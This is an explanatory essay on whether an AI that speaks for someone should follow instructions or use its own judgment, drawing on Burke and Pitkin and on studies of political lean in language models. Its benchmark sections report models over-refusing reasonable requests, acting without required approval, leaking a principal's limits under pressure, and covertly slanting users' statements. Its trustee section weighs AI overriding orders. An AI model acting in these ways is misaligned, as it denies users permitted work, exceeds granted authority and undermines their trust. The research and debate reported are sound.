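# Should an AI that speaks for a person act as a delegate or a trustee?

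## What it means for an AI to speak for someone

To represent someone is to speak or act on that person's behalf. Political theorists have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about how much freedom a representative should have. A delegate follows the stated views and instructions of the people represented. A trustee uses independent judgment about what serves them, a role Edmund Burke defended to the voters of Bristol in 1774. The debate was about members of legislatures, but it now also applies to AI. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write letters, speeches and press releases for their users, and AI agents built on these models can also take actions, such as sending a message or negotiating a price. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) calls this AI-mediated communication, an older term from communication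 research for communication in which an agent "modifies, augments, or generates messages on behalf of a communicator". The model's training may have left it with views that the communicator rejects, in which case it matters whether the message expresses the model's views or the communicator's.

Suppose a city council holds a public hearing on a resolution asking the national government to admit more immigrants. A resident who wants less immigration asks an AI agent to write a three-minute statement against the resolution and read it aloud. The resident is the principal, the person for whom the AI speaks or acts. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the company or body that offers the model as a product or service, which could be the developer or a small firm with an app for public comments. The council members and everyone else listening are the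 audience. When nobody tells this model whose views to express, its answers favor more immigration. The resident and the model therefore have a value conflict, meaning that the principal's views and the model's leanings would lead to different statements.

Whether an AI speaks for someone depends partly on its audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the philosopher Wendy Salkin's account, on which a party can become an informal representative simply because listeners treat it as one, for instance by taking its statements as those of the group it seems to speak for. A council does something similar when it enters the AI's words in the record as the resident's. If the statement concedes that immigration has helped the city, the council will attribute that concession to the resident, and if the AI drops an argument, the council won't hear it.

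### Where a model's leanings come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. During post-training, the developer turns this base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, followed by preference optimization, in which it learns to favor the kind of answer that raters preferred. The text used in both stages already contains opinions, so the model can express political opinions that nobody wrote into the program.

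Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models and sorted the documents by political leaning. The great majority had no leaning. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to about 6.3. The stances in the data correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration, and most base models showed the pattern before any post-training. A correlation across eight issues cannot establish that the training data caused the models' stances, but it is what one would expect if it did.

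Post-training can substantially change the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions to models at many points during post-training and measured how often the answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each topic. In their leading example, a base model answered neutrally when asked whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", while the finished model's answer supported immigration. Fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. Preference optimization on standard data then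 changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values.

A developer can make a model lean one way on immigration without deciding to. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how this happens by building training sets in which a known share of the answers, p, matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, and the rest matched the majority view of an opposing group. Among the trained model's answers that matched either group's view, they computed the fraction that matched the first group's. Training amplifies an imbalance when that fraction is further from one half than p is, on the same side. If 70 percent of the training answers match the Democratic view and 85 percent of the model's counted answers do, the amplification is 0.15.

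All five training recipes that Liu and colleagues tried produced amplification on questions covered in training. On other questions, the models still shifted toward the better-represented group, but by less. Having the models reason before answering reduced the amplification but did not remove the preference for that group. Smaller models trained on the first model's outputs also acquired the preference, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions.

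A model's trained dispositions are the views and tendencies it shows when no one tells it whose views to express. They differ between models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' reactions to politicians' social media posts and found that most current models favor posts by Democrats and oppose posts by Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues found more variety when they asked six chatbots for Swedish-language texts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. When the requests were worded neutrally, OpenAI's model produced mostly balanced text on 77 of the proposals. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more restrictive on migration than the others. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged about +1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favor), while the other five averaged close to zero. The model at the imagined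 hearing has a common slant, but the resident could have picked a model with a different one.

A neutral default would not solve the problem either. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini wrote texts on immigration, and three other models graded them on a scale from -2 to 2. When the requests were realistic and even-handed, the texts averaged exactly zero. When the requests were for texts favoring more immigration, the texts averaged 1.82 to 1.84 on that side, depending on how Chalkidis constructed the prompts. Texts requested to favor less immigration averaged only 0.54 to 0.85 on the other side, below the grade for substantially taking that side. A resident who wanted a statement favoring less immigration would have received a weaker one than a neighbor who wanted the opposite.

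Value leakage occurs when a model's own values influence its output against the user's wishes, and it is covert when the model does not disclose it. The scores alone do not prove leakage, because other causes, such as a developer's precautions against hateful text, could also make restrictive statements milder. But in either case the resident would have the same weak statement, and probably no way to tell.

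### Why the dispute persists

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the most influential account of the dispute between the delegate and trustee views in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She held that, so far as the dispute concerns the meaning of representation, "both sides are right". A representative must really act, which requires some independence, but the people represented must also in some sense be acting through the representative, which requires that their wishes count. A courier meets only the second condition, having no decisions to make, and the guardian of an infant meets only the first, because the infant has no considered wishes to follow. Representation falls between these cases. The tension arises because the person represented is, in Pitkin's phrase, "capable of action and judgment", and so can object to what the representative has done.

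The difficulty remains even with a single principal whose wishes are clear, because representing someone does not always mean doing what they would do. Pitkin gives the example of attending a financial conference for Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would despair at the numbers and probably make the wrong decision, and nobody sends a representative to do that. Persona fidelity is the measure of how closely a model's output matches the views and manner of the person it is told to speak for. At the hearing, the resident presumably wants the AI to match their views closely, but a resident who freezes in front of a microphone does not want the AI to freeze too.

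Pitkin's own standard requires a representative to act in the principal's interest and in a way that responds to the principal's wishes, so that the principal does not object. The wishes need not direct every act, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". This rules out the extremes but allows several approaches. A representative might act only on explicit instructions, might act as the principal would probably want until instructions arrive and then obey them, or might do whatever seems best unless that would break a promise. These approaches differ in discretion, the room a representative has to depart from instructions or fill gaps in them. Even a strict delegate needs some discretion, because a council member may ask the AI a question that the resident never foresaw, and silence would also be a choice made on the resident's behalf.

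According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin advises people to keep the paradox rather than resolve it, by protecting the autonomy of both parties. The representative makes decisions based on an understanding of the principal's interests, and the principal's preferences shape the verdict on how well the representative did. The second part is more demanding for an AI, because the resident can only judge a statement that they have seen, or heard about afterwards in enough detail to object.

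### Rehfeld's three questions

Much of the confusion in the old debate comes from treating several questions as one. In *Representation Rethought*, Andrew Rehfeld (2009) argued that the choice between delegate and trustee combines three questions: whose good the representative seeks, whose judgment decides, and how far the representative responds to sanctions such as losing the next election. Two possible answers to each question give eight types of representative instead of two. For example, a representative could rely wholly on private judgment while pursuing the good of one district, or follow instructions exactly while caring nothing for re-election.

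Burke's trustee aimed at the good of the whole nation. An AI that uses its own judgment need not do this. It could judge which arguments will help the resident most and leave the good of the city to the council, whose job is to hear the other side. If the AI softened the resident's statement because it thought more immigration would be better for everyone, it would be a trustee in Burke's fuller sense, which the resident did not ask for. From here on, "trustee" means a representative who judges independently what serves the *principal*, unless the context makes clear that a wider good is at stake.

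It is harder to say whose judgment decides when the representative is an AI. A legislator either trusts a personal view or defers to someone else's. When a model departs from its instructions, it applies judgment formed by training data and a developer's choices, so its own judgment is difficult to separate from a third party's. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which four models voted on policies for a hundred invented American voters. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, over shorter and longer periods, and voted for the higher total. On a proposal to increase immigration into the United States, average support was 59 percent in the delegate condition and 92 percent in the trustee condition when long-term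 effects counted most. The models also favored the proposal by default, so the instruction to consider the voters' interests moved the votes toward the models' existing position. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment cannot show whether those votes would have served any real person's interests better.

Voters can punish a representative by removing them from office, but the resident can't punish a model this way. The resident can complain, stop paying or switch to a competitor, and a deployer can replace the model, but these penalties fall on companies. They may eventually affect the model through retraining, long after the hearing is over.

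The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has pointed out that where sanctions work badly, as they do here, a principal can instead put effort into choosing a representative who already wants the same things. The principal can then expect accountability in its older sense, in which the representative explains what it did and why, and ideally answers questions about it. A resident could in principle choose an AI this way, but would need to know each model's leanings on immigration, which few users can find out.

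### Conflicts over facts, values and harm

Whether the AI should give way to the resident also depends on what they disagree about. Suppose the resident's notes state that the city's foreign-born population doubled in five years, but public figures show a rise of 10 percent. This is a conflict over facts, which independent evidence can settle, and the resident has an interest in not being corrected from the dais. If the notes instead argue for slower change because the resident values a settled community above economic growth, the conflict is over values, and no statistic can prove the resident wrong. If the notes accuse a named immigrant family of crimes without evidence, the conflict is over harm to people who have not agreed to bear it. The case for an open refusal, in which the AI declines all or part of the task and tells the resident so, is much stronger here than when the resident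 merely prefers a quieter city.

Researchers use versions of the distinction between facts and values when they design tests. Bhatia and colleagues excluded questions such as what the current immigration rate is, because answering them requires recall but no normative judgment. Fulay and colleagues compared contested policies, including immigration, with policies on which experts broadly agree, such as vaccination requirements and the safety of genetically modified food. The distinction is imprecise. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus can change and does not guarantee a single correct policy. A proposal to require vaccination also involves a view about liberty as well as vaccines.

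Ordinary readers have trouble with the distinction too. When Chalkidis asked people to sort prompts by what the user wanted, most of their mistakes came from taking requests for a value judgment, such as whether mass immigration is "generally beneficial to the host country", for requests for information. An AI that makes the same mistake could treat the resident's values as factual errors and rewrite them. This seems to me the error most likely to go unnoticed.

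### Where the analogy with legislators is weak

A legislator has thousands of constituents who disagree with one another, so even a devoted delegate needs some rule for combining their wishes and cannot ask all of them about every amendment. An AI speaking for one resident can ask that person a question the night before the hearing and have an answer within minutes. This removes one of the usual excuses for discretion, that the representative cannot know what the principal wants. The AI still needs some discretion, as the case of Jones shows, and the resident may be out of reach once the council starts asking questions.

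The resident authorizes an AI by opening an app and typing a request, often without knowing which model the app runs on. Unlike a member of parliament, the AI is not elected, but neither are many other representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that advocacy groups, international organizations and corporations now speak and act for people who never voted for them. For much of what an AI does at a hearing, a hired spokesperson or a lawyer may be a closer comparison than a legislator, because the AI speaks but the council votes.

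People also dispute whether a language model has views at all. The traditional case for the trustee appeals to the representative's judgment and conscience, and it is unclear whether a model has either in the relevant sense. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating the patterns they found as direct evidence of an underlying ideology, since safety policies, system instructions and the composition of the training data could all produce them. On this view, the resident really disagrees with the developer, or with the people who wrote a great many web pages. That would weaken the case for letting the model follow its own opinion, but the statement would still be tilted.

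The last difference is scale. A legislator's bias affects one vote in an assembly whose other members have other biases, but a single model can write for hundreds of residents, including those on opposite sides of the same hearing, and bias all their statements in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues raise a related worry that widespread use of AI trustees could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models.

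## The case for the AI as delegate

A company whose model exercises judgment for millions of people gains influence over all of them. One remedy is to leave the judgment with the people. On the delegate view, the AI should say what its principal wants said, and say it well, whatever the model's default position. The resident at the immigration hearing decides what to argue, the AI supplies the words, and the council decides whether the argument is good. The delegate may warn the resident about a weak point, ask questions or openly refuse a harmful task, but if it accepts the task, it must not argue for something milder than the resident wants.

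### The tradition of binding instructions

Under an imperative mandate, a system that goes back to the Middle Ages, voters give their representatives binding instructions and may dismiss those who disobey. Most representative democracies now use the opposite, a free mandate, and many prohibit binding instructions. France's constitution of 1791 did so on the ground that each deputy represented the whole nation. The imperative mandate returned briefly in the revolutionary assemblies of Paris in 1793, and again in the Paris Commune.

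Instructions also played a part in American independence. In June 1776, Maryland's delegates walked out of the Continental Congress over a resolution to declare independence. As Commonplace's *Instructions* recounts, Samuel Chase and others then took the question back to the counties. At least four county conventions instructed their delegates to the Maryland Convention to have Maryland's delegates in Congress vote for independence, and the Maryland Convention reversed its position.

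Henry Cruger, a merchant from New York who led Bristol's radicals, championed instructions in the city. According to Underdown's *Bristol and Burke*, the radicals adopted him as their candidate after trying without success to instruct the city's two sitting members to vote for parliamentary reform. Cruger won 3,565 votes in 1774, and Burke took the second seat with 2,707. Cruger then told the crowd that electors "have a right to instruct their members" and promised to follow their directions. Burke answered this promise in his famous speech. The totals do not measure support for binding instructions, because Cruger was a well-known local man and Burke was a stranger whose supporters nominated him on the second day of voting. The promise did not secure Cruger's seat either, since he lost it in 1780 and regained it in 1784.

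In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke conceded to Cruger that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. He objected that legislation requires reason and judgment, and that instructions let people decide three hundred miles from where others hear the arguments. He also said that Parliament was not a congress of ambassadors, in which each "Agent and Advocate" defends one interest against the rest. But an AI that reads out a resident's statement is much like one of those ambassadors, because the council deliberates and the resident contributes one view for it to consider. Burke's argument therefore has little force against an AI that speaks for someone, and considerably more against one that casts a vote binding other people.

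### Why the principal's views should win

One argument for the delegate is autonomy. The council will attribute the statement to the resident, and the neighbors may hold it against the resident, so the resident should decide what goes in it. People are entitled to take positions that others consider mistaken. They lose some of that freedom if the tool they use to express themselves works properly only for positions its maker likes.

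OpenAI has made a version of this argument from a model developer's perspective. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI's instructions rank first, followed by those of deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers) and then those of users. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

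In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and cover the industry's regulatory problems, but it breaks the rules if it first makes the user address ethical questions. By the same reasoning, a resident who asks for a statement against immigration should not receive a preface about the benefits of immigration. Objectivity is a default that users can override with an explicit instruction, and a request for a one-sided statement is explicit enough.

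This delegation is only partial. Users cannot override the hard rules, which mostly forbid contributing to catastrophic risks, physical harm or lawbreaking, and a deployer's instructions can outrank a user's. OpenAI also resolves ambiguities in the Model Spec by its broader goals, so its view of the good keeps some influence. In October 2026 it revised the document to let models use more judgment where instructions run out. The original argument does not depend on these details. A developer that lets its model overrule users for society's sake has to decide what is good for society, which users never chose it to do.

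Delegation also protects people with unpopular views. Under a delegate rule, the resident and a neighbor who wants more immigration should both get the best statement the AI can write. If the AI decides which positions deserve a strong case, how well it represents people depends on how far they agree with it. Chalkidis's finding that texts favoring less immigration came out weaker is an example of this inequality, whatever caused it. A weak statement does little harm when other speakers will make the same case, but someone with an unpopular view may be the only speaker on their side.

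Concentrated influence is dangerous because a lean shared by many statements does not average out. Suppose that n residents use AI to write statements to a council, and that statement i departs from its author's view by b + eᵢ, where b is a lean common to all the statements and eᵢ is an error specific to that one. The average departure is then b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the second term shrinks as n grows, but b stays the same. The errors of a thousand speechwriters with varied politics would mostly cancel out, but a thousand copies of one model share the lean b, so the council sees a shift in public opinion that never happened. A delegate rule aims to make b zero, although telling a model to act as a delegate does not guarantee this, since its values may still covertly influence the text.

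### A political proxy for each voter

The most ambitious proposal for delegation comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book, they begin by observing that voters send their representatives very little information. A voter chooses between candidates every few years and perhaps answers yes or no to some ballot measures. An AI that had learned the voter's preferences could convey far more. In the modest version, the AI helps the voter decide on ballot measures and asks questions when it is unsure of the voter's position. In a more speculative version, it casts the votes itself. In the most radical version, millions of these AIs debate and vote in a huge legislature, and each one refers the issues its voter cares about most back to that voter.

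The most optimistic reason to build such a system, according to Schneier and Sanders, is greater equality. Where each district elects one member, a group that is a minority in every district may never elect anyone. Even direct democracy favors the affluent and motivated, who vote more. If everyone had equal access to a proxy, minorities and people who vote less would have a more equal say, though they could still be outvoted.

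The proxy would learn when to consult the voter by guessing their answer to a new policy question and then checking with them. After a wrong guess, the proxy would ask more often, and the voter would have a better idea of how far to trust it. Schneier and Sanders accept that the plan fails if the proxy misunderstands voters, if hackers get into it, or if it favors the views of the corporation that built it. It is also hard to call this proxy a delegate. Cruger promised to obey instructions that people had actually given, but a proxy that votes on a question the voter has never considered is following a prediction, which carries less authority than an instruction.

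### What an agent owes its principal in law

The law already has detailed rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, draws five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law. An agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Obedience means staying within actual authority, the powers the principal has granted. These duties allow a good deal of initiative. A diligent agent looks for remedies the principal never mentioned, but uses them for the principal's ends.

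Liu built a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench that defines the duties as events a program can detect in the record of a negotiation. The model under test negotiates, for example, a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle for a simulated principal who sets two thresholds. The model may accept any offer that meets the higher threshold, must ask about offers between the two, and must never accept one below the lower threshold, which economists call the reservation value.

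| Duty | What the agent must do | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Never bind the principal to terms worse than their limit | A deal below the current reservation value |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority granted | A deal in the ask-first range, or the sharing of a protected document, without approval |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's sensitive facts, weaknesses and limit private | One of these in a message to the other side |
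| Candor | Make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf | A request that the principal approve an amount nobody offered |
| Diligence | Pursue available remedies | Whether the agent escalates when an institution stonewalls |

The candor check is narrow because the published scores exclude false claims made to the other side. Liu's main measure, faithful success, requires the correct outcome and no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu counts candor and diligence separately.

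The benchmark has 252 situations, each played against seven tactics, for 1,764 scenarios. The tactics include very low offers, false urgency and hidden instructions to the agent in the other side's messages. The other side's bargaining follows a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10 percent of the scenarios, the only correct outcome is to walk away.

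A simple program with careful rules achieved faithful success in 92 percent of the test scenarios. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 6 to 75 percent. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48 percent of which breached at least one of the three main duties. They revealed the principal's limit much more often than they broke it. In one exchange, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would settle for $145, and the deal closed at $145.

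Liu measures the harm from such a remark using the surplus, (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal, r the reservation value and v* the best result a faithful agent could achieve. The surplus is zero when a deal is exactly at the limit. When Liu made the careful program disclose its limit in one sentence, its average surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. Real opponents might exploit the remark less fully than the script does. The models were also fairly small, at up to 120 billion parameters, and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

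An agent could keep every secret by refusing to say anything. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, therefore included excessive refusal in PrincipalBench, a set of 75 multi-turn items. Five of its six categories cover ways of failing the principal in front of others:

- revealing a private fact;
- giving in to pressure;
- hinting that the principal is desperate;
- putting a secret into a document;
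- mishandling a third party's confidences.

The sixth category tests whether agents refuse the principal's own reasonable requests, such as summarizing the principal's notes. Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core set of 36 items, and other models judged whether each response harmed the principal. Nine models were each judged to have harmed the principal in under 20 percent of cases. For three others, including OpenAI's older GPT-5, the rate was 53.6 to 75.3 percent, almost entirely because of refusals. The remaining model fell in between.

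The same model can perform quite differently on the two benchmarks, which a single loyalty score would hide. Qwen3.5-27B had the worst score on PrincipalBench because it refused so often, yet in Liu's negotiations it closed deals in 74 percent of scenarios and disclosed the principal's limit in 33 percent.

Li and Shi concluded that leaking and refusing trade off, since none of the prompts or training methods they tried eliminated both. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, give some reason to doubt that the tradeoff is fundamental. They trained small models against a simulated opponent that tries to reconstruct private facts from the agent's replies. The reward was U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task and L is the share of private information leaked, weighted by how damaging each fact is. On PrincipalBench, one of their models cut its refusals of legitimate requests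 from 41.7 to 11.1 percent, and its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0 to 10.2 percent.

Huang and colleagues also built the largest of the three benchmarks, LoyalAgent-Bench, with 10,298 samples in 42 types of scenario across six domains. Three domains test whether an agent leaks information that the other side can exploit. The other three test whether it makes the right decision for the principal when someone has planted manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements of a financial product. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a leakage score of 11 percent and made the right decision 88 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 19 and 84 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 37 and 59 percent before training and 6 and 71 percent after. In a sample of replies, false or misleading statements were about as rare after training as before, at no more than 3.1 percent. Huang and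 colleagues treat truthfulness, law and safety as limits on loyalty, so a loyal agent in their sense can withhold the principal's budget but can't lie about it.

These results suggest that developers can train models to be faithful delegates, and that many models still need this training. But all three benchmarks measure loyalty under pressure from another party. None tests whether a model stays loyal to a principal whose politics conflict with the model's trained dispositions, as the resident's do.

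### When instructions run out

A council member might ask whether the resident would accept more immigration if the city built more housing. If the resident's notes don't mention housing, critics of the delegate view say the AI representative must use its own judgment.

When the instructions leave a gap, though, the AI can ask the resident rather than apply its own values. If there is no time, it can answer as the resident probably would, or tell the council that it has no instructions on that point. In Liu's benchmark, asking takes only one turn and can give the agent authority it lacked. A principal can also sort decisions in advance, as the two thresholds do. The resident might let the AI answer questions about the notes, require it to send a text message before discussing any compromise, and forbid it to endorse the resolution.

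Models do not yet follow such arrangements reliably. In 2 to 23 percent of episodes, depending on the model, they accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval. After a principal tightened a limit, 13 percent of the agreements they then reached met the old limit but not the new one. Ordinary software can prevent some of these failures. Liu added code that checked one model's binding actions, which eliminated nearly all its unauthorized agreements. However, the model still revealed secrets in its messages, and its faithful success did not significantly improve.

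Asking the person works less well for the political proxy. A voter who must answer questions about hundreds of ballot measures gains little from having a proxy. If the proxy stops asking, much depends on how well it predicts the voter's answers.

### When the principal might think again

People also hold views they would drop if they knew more. The resident might abandon the claim about the city's foreign-born population after seeing the public figures. The objection is that a strict delegate represents the resident's ignorance along with their values.

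But the AI can share its information with the resident instead of acting on it alone. It can point out the error the night before the hearing and let the resident decide how to change the argument. A trustee that silently argues for what the resident would think if better informed relies on a prediction the resident can't correct. That prediction may also be biased toward the model's own position, as the immigration votes in Fulay and colleagues' experiment suggest.

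Advice does not fully answer the objection, because the resident may ignore it and some good arguments will come up only at the hearing. Drawing on Aristotle, Schneier and Sanders raise a deeper version of the objection in the AI Frontiers excerpt. People form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so an AI cannot simply find them already formed. If proxies do all the debating and report the result, the people they represent may no longer have considered views to pass on. This is a good reason not to hand all of politics to a proxy, but a much weaker reason not to let an AI read out a three-minute statement. An AI trustee would leave the resident with even less to think about than a delegate would.

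### Delegation and flattery

Burke told the voters of Bristol, "A flatterer you do not wish for". The charge against the delegate is that a representative who always follows instructions just tells people what they want to hear. AI researchers call the corresponding fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or defer to the person it is talking to, even when that person is wrong.

A delegate's statement can look sycophantic because it agrees with its principal, but it is addressed to someone else. When the AI tells the council why the resident opposes the resolution, it presents the position as the resident's. Telling the resident that the position is correct would be the AI's own assessment, which should be honest. The AI can write the strongest possible statement and also warn the resident that the second argument will not hold up under questioning. OpenAI's Model Spec permits both,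 since users can steer a text's point of view and the AI should avoid sycophancy by default.

Sycophancy makes an AI a worse delegate. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car for someone who will take no less than $12,000. A buyer makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts. Li and Shi attribute such failures to a habit of deferring to the current speaker, which also produces sycophancy toward users, though their experiments do not isolate that cause. At the hearing, an AI with this habit might concede a point simply because a council member pressed it.

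The distinction can still blur in practice. A resident who reads a polished version of their own opinion may take the polish as evidence that the opinion is right. Schneier and Sanders worry about feedback loops in which people come to believe an AI's version of their preferences and move toward extremes. An AI delegate can reduce this risk by sending the resident its criticisms along with the draft, even if the resident didn't ask for them.

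## The case for the AI as trustee

Criticism sent with a draft helps only if the principal reads it in time. The resident may be at work when the council amends the resolution, or may never open the message. On the trustee view, an AI that sees a better way to serve its principal than following the instructions should take it. It should give the principal's wishes great weight but need not treat them as final. At the hearing, a trustee might drop an argument that an amendment has made pointless, or support a compromise that the resident never mentioned in the notes.

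### Burke's argument, premise by premise

The passage on instructions fills only a few paragraphs of the speech that Burke gave in Bristol in 1774. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A representative must put the constituents' interests before his own.
2. He owes them his judgment as well as his hard work.
3. Making laws is a matter of reason and judgment, not of will.
4. Judgment should follow discussion, but binding instructions settle the question before the discussion starts.
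5. Constituents sometimes form hasty opinions that conflict with the real good of the community.
6. Parliament is one assembly that seeks the good of the whole nation.

Burke concluded that a representative should always listen to constituents' opinions but should not sacrifice his own judgment and conscience to them.

The point about discussion applies most easily to AI. The resident writes the notes on Monday, and on Thursday the AI hears the other speakers before it has to answer a question. The AI may also be better informed, for example because it has read a long housing study that the resident had no time to read. Both advantages shrink if the AI can reach the resident before it answers.

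Burke's point about the whole nation does not fit an AI that speaks for one person, and neither does his account of where his judgment came from. He called it a trust from Providence, for whose abuse he was "deeply answerable", and nobody can say that about judgment that a company trained into a model.

A trustee's duty to put interests above opinions applies in part to an AI. In 1774 Burke contrasted hasty local opinion with the good of the wider community. In *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol* (1780), he applied the contrast to his constituents' own good, saying he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions". Some voters were angry that he had supported trade concessions to Ireland. He replied that Parliament had refused modest concessions and then had to make far larger ones, once forty thousand Irishmen were in arms. He had looked to the opinions his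 voters would hold "five years hence". An AI could reason the same way about a principal's future opinions, provided it can predict them.

Burke kept this independence for his own conduct as a legislator and delivered other people's messages faithfully. In the same speech, he described running errands for individual constituents at the Treasury, the Admiralty and the Customs House, more like a ship-broker than a member of Parliament. When the city petitioned against a bill he supported on imprisonment for debt, he said he presented the petition with a strong recommendation, although he disagreed with it. An AI that reads out the resident's statement is doing something close to presenting the petition.

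### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) developed a more detailed version of Burke's appeal to future opinions. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

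Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky lists several: they know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together" with others. The further the extrapolation goes, the less it resembles telling Fred about a box. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which it can become doubtful:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
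- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, for example because the person's views could develop in several directions.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.

Correcting the resident's figure for the foreign-born population takes little extrapolation, since the resident would probably accept the correction on seeing the public records. Predicting that the resident would favor more immigration after a year of study takes much more. That prediction is also highly uncertain, because people who study immigration for a year still disagree about it.

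Yudkowsky was proposing a goal for a superintelligent AI that would act for humankind as a whole, and did not recommend the same freedom for ordinary helpers. He thought a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie warning him that his wish was deadly, then granting it because he insisted. An AI at a council hearing has powers much closer to a friend's than to a genie's.

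Under the proposal, doubt about what people would want should also count much more heavily against taking a positive step than against preventing a regrettable one. If the doubt grows too large, the AI should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. For an AI representative, this would favor delaying an irreversible message until the principal confirms it over sending a message the principal never asked for.

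### Inferring preferences from orders

Yudkowsky left the method of extrapolation as "something complicated". *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version mathematically. In each round of its model, a person gives an order to a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system), and the robot either follows it or does something else. Each action a has a list of features, φ(a), such as its cost or how long it takes. The person gives each feature a weight, and θ is the list of weights. An action's value to the person is the weighted sum θᵀφ(a). The person knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from the orders.

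The person's orders are informative but imperfect. The probability that the person orders action a is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(a)/β), where β measures how erratic the person is. The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders at random when β is very large. With β = 2, the value used in most of the simulations, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth two points less.

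Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order. Their measure of what the person gains from the robot's independence is the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, because its action is always the ordered one. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. The best robot in the model starts with a range of possible weights, updates it after every order, and takes the action with the highest expected value. If its model of the person is right, its Δ is never negative, because the ordered action is always among its options and the one it picks must do at least as well on average.

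Suppose an AI files comments on bar license applications for a resident. Nine times, the resident has asked it to oppose late opening hours near homes. The tenth time, in a hurry, the resident types an instruction to support a bar that will stay open until 3 a.m. on the resident's own street. An AI that infers preferences might treat the instruction as a slip and file an objection. If it was a slip, the resident is better off than with a strict delegate, which would have supported the bar.

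The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns what the person wants, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available action. It can eventually help an erratic person more, because there are more mistakes to correct, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

These results change when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among ten actions. A robot that considered irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should have but still had a positive Δ. A robot that left out features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and its Δ could fall below zero, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. In the licensing example, the bar might belong to the resident's daughter. An AI whose model left out family loyalty would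 treat the instruction as a mistake and work against the resident's actual wishes.

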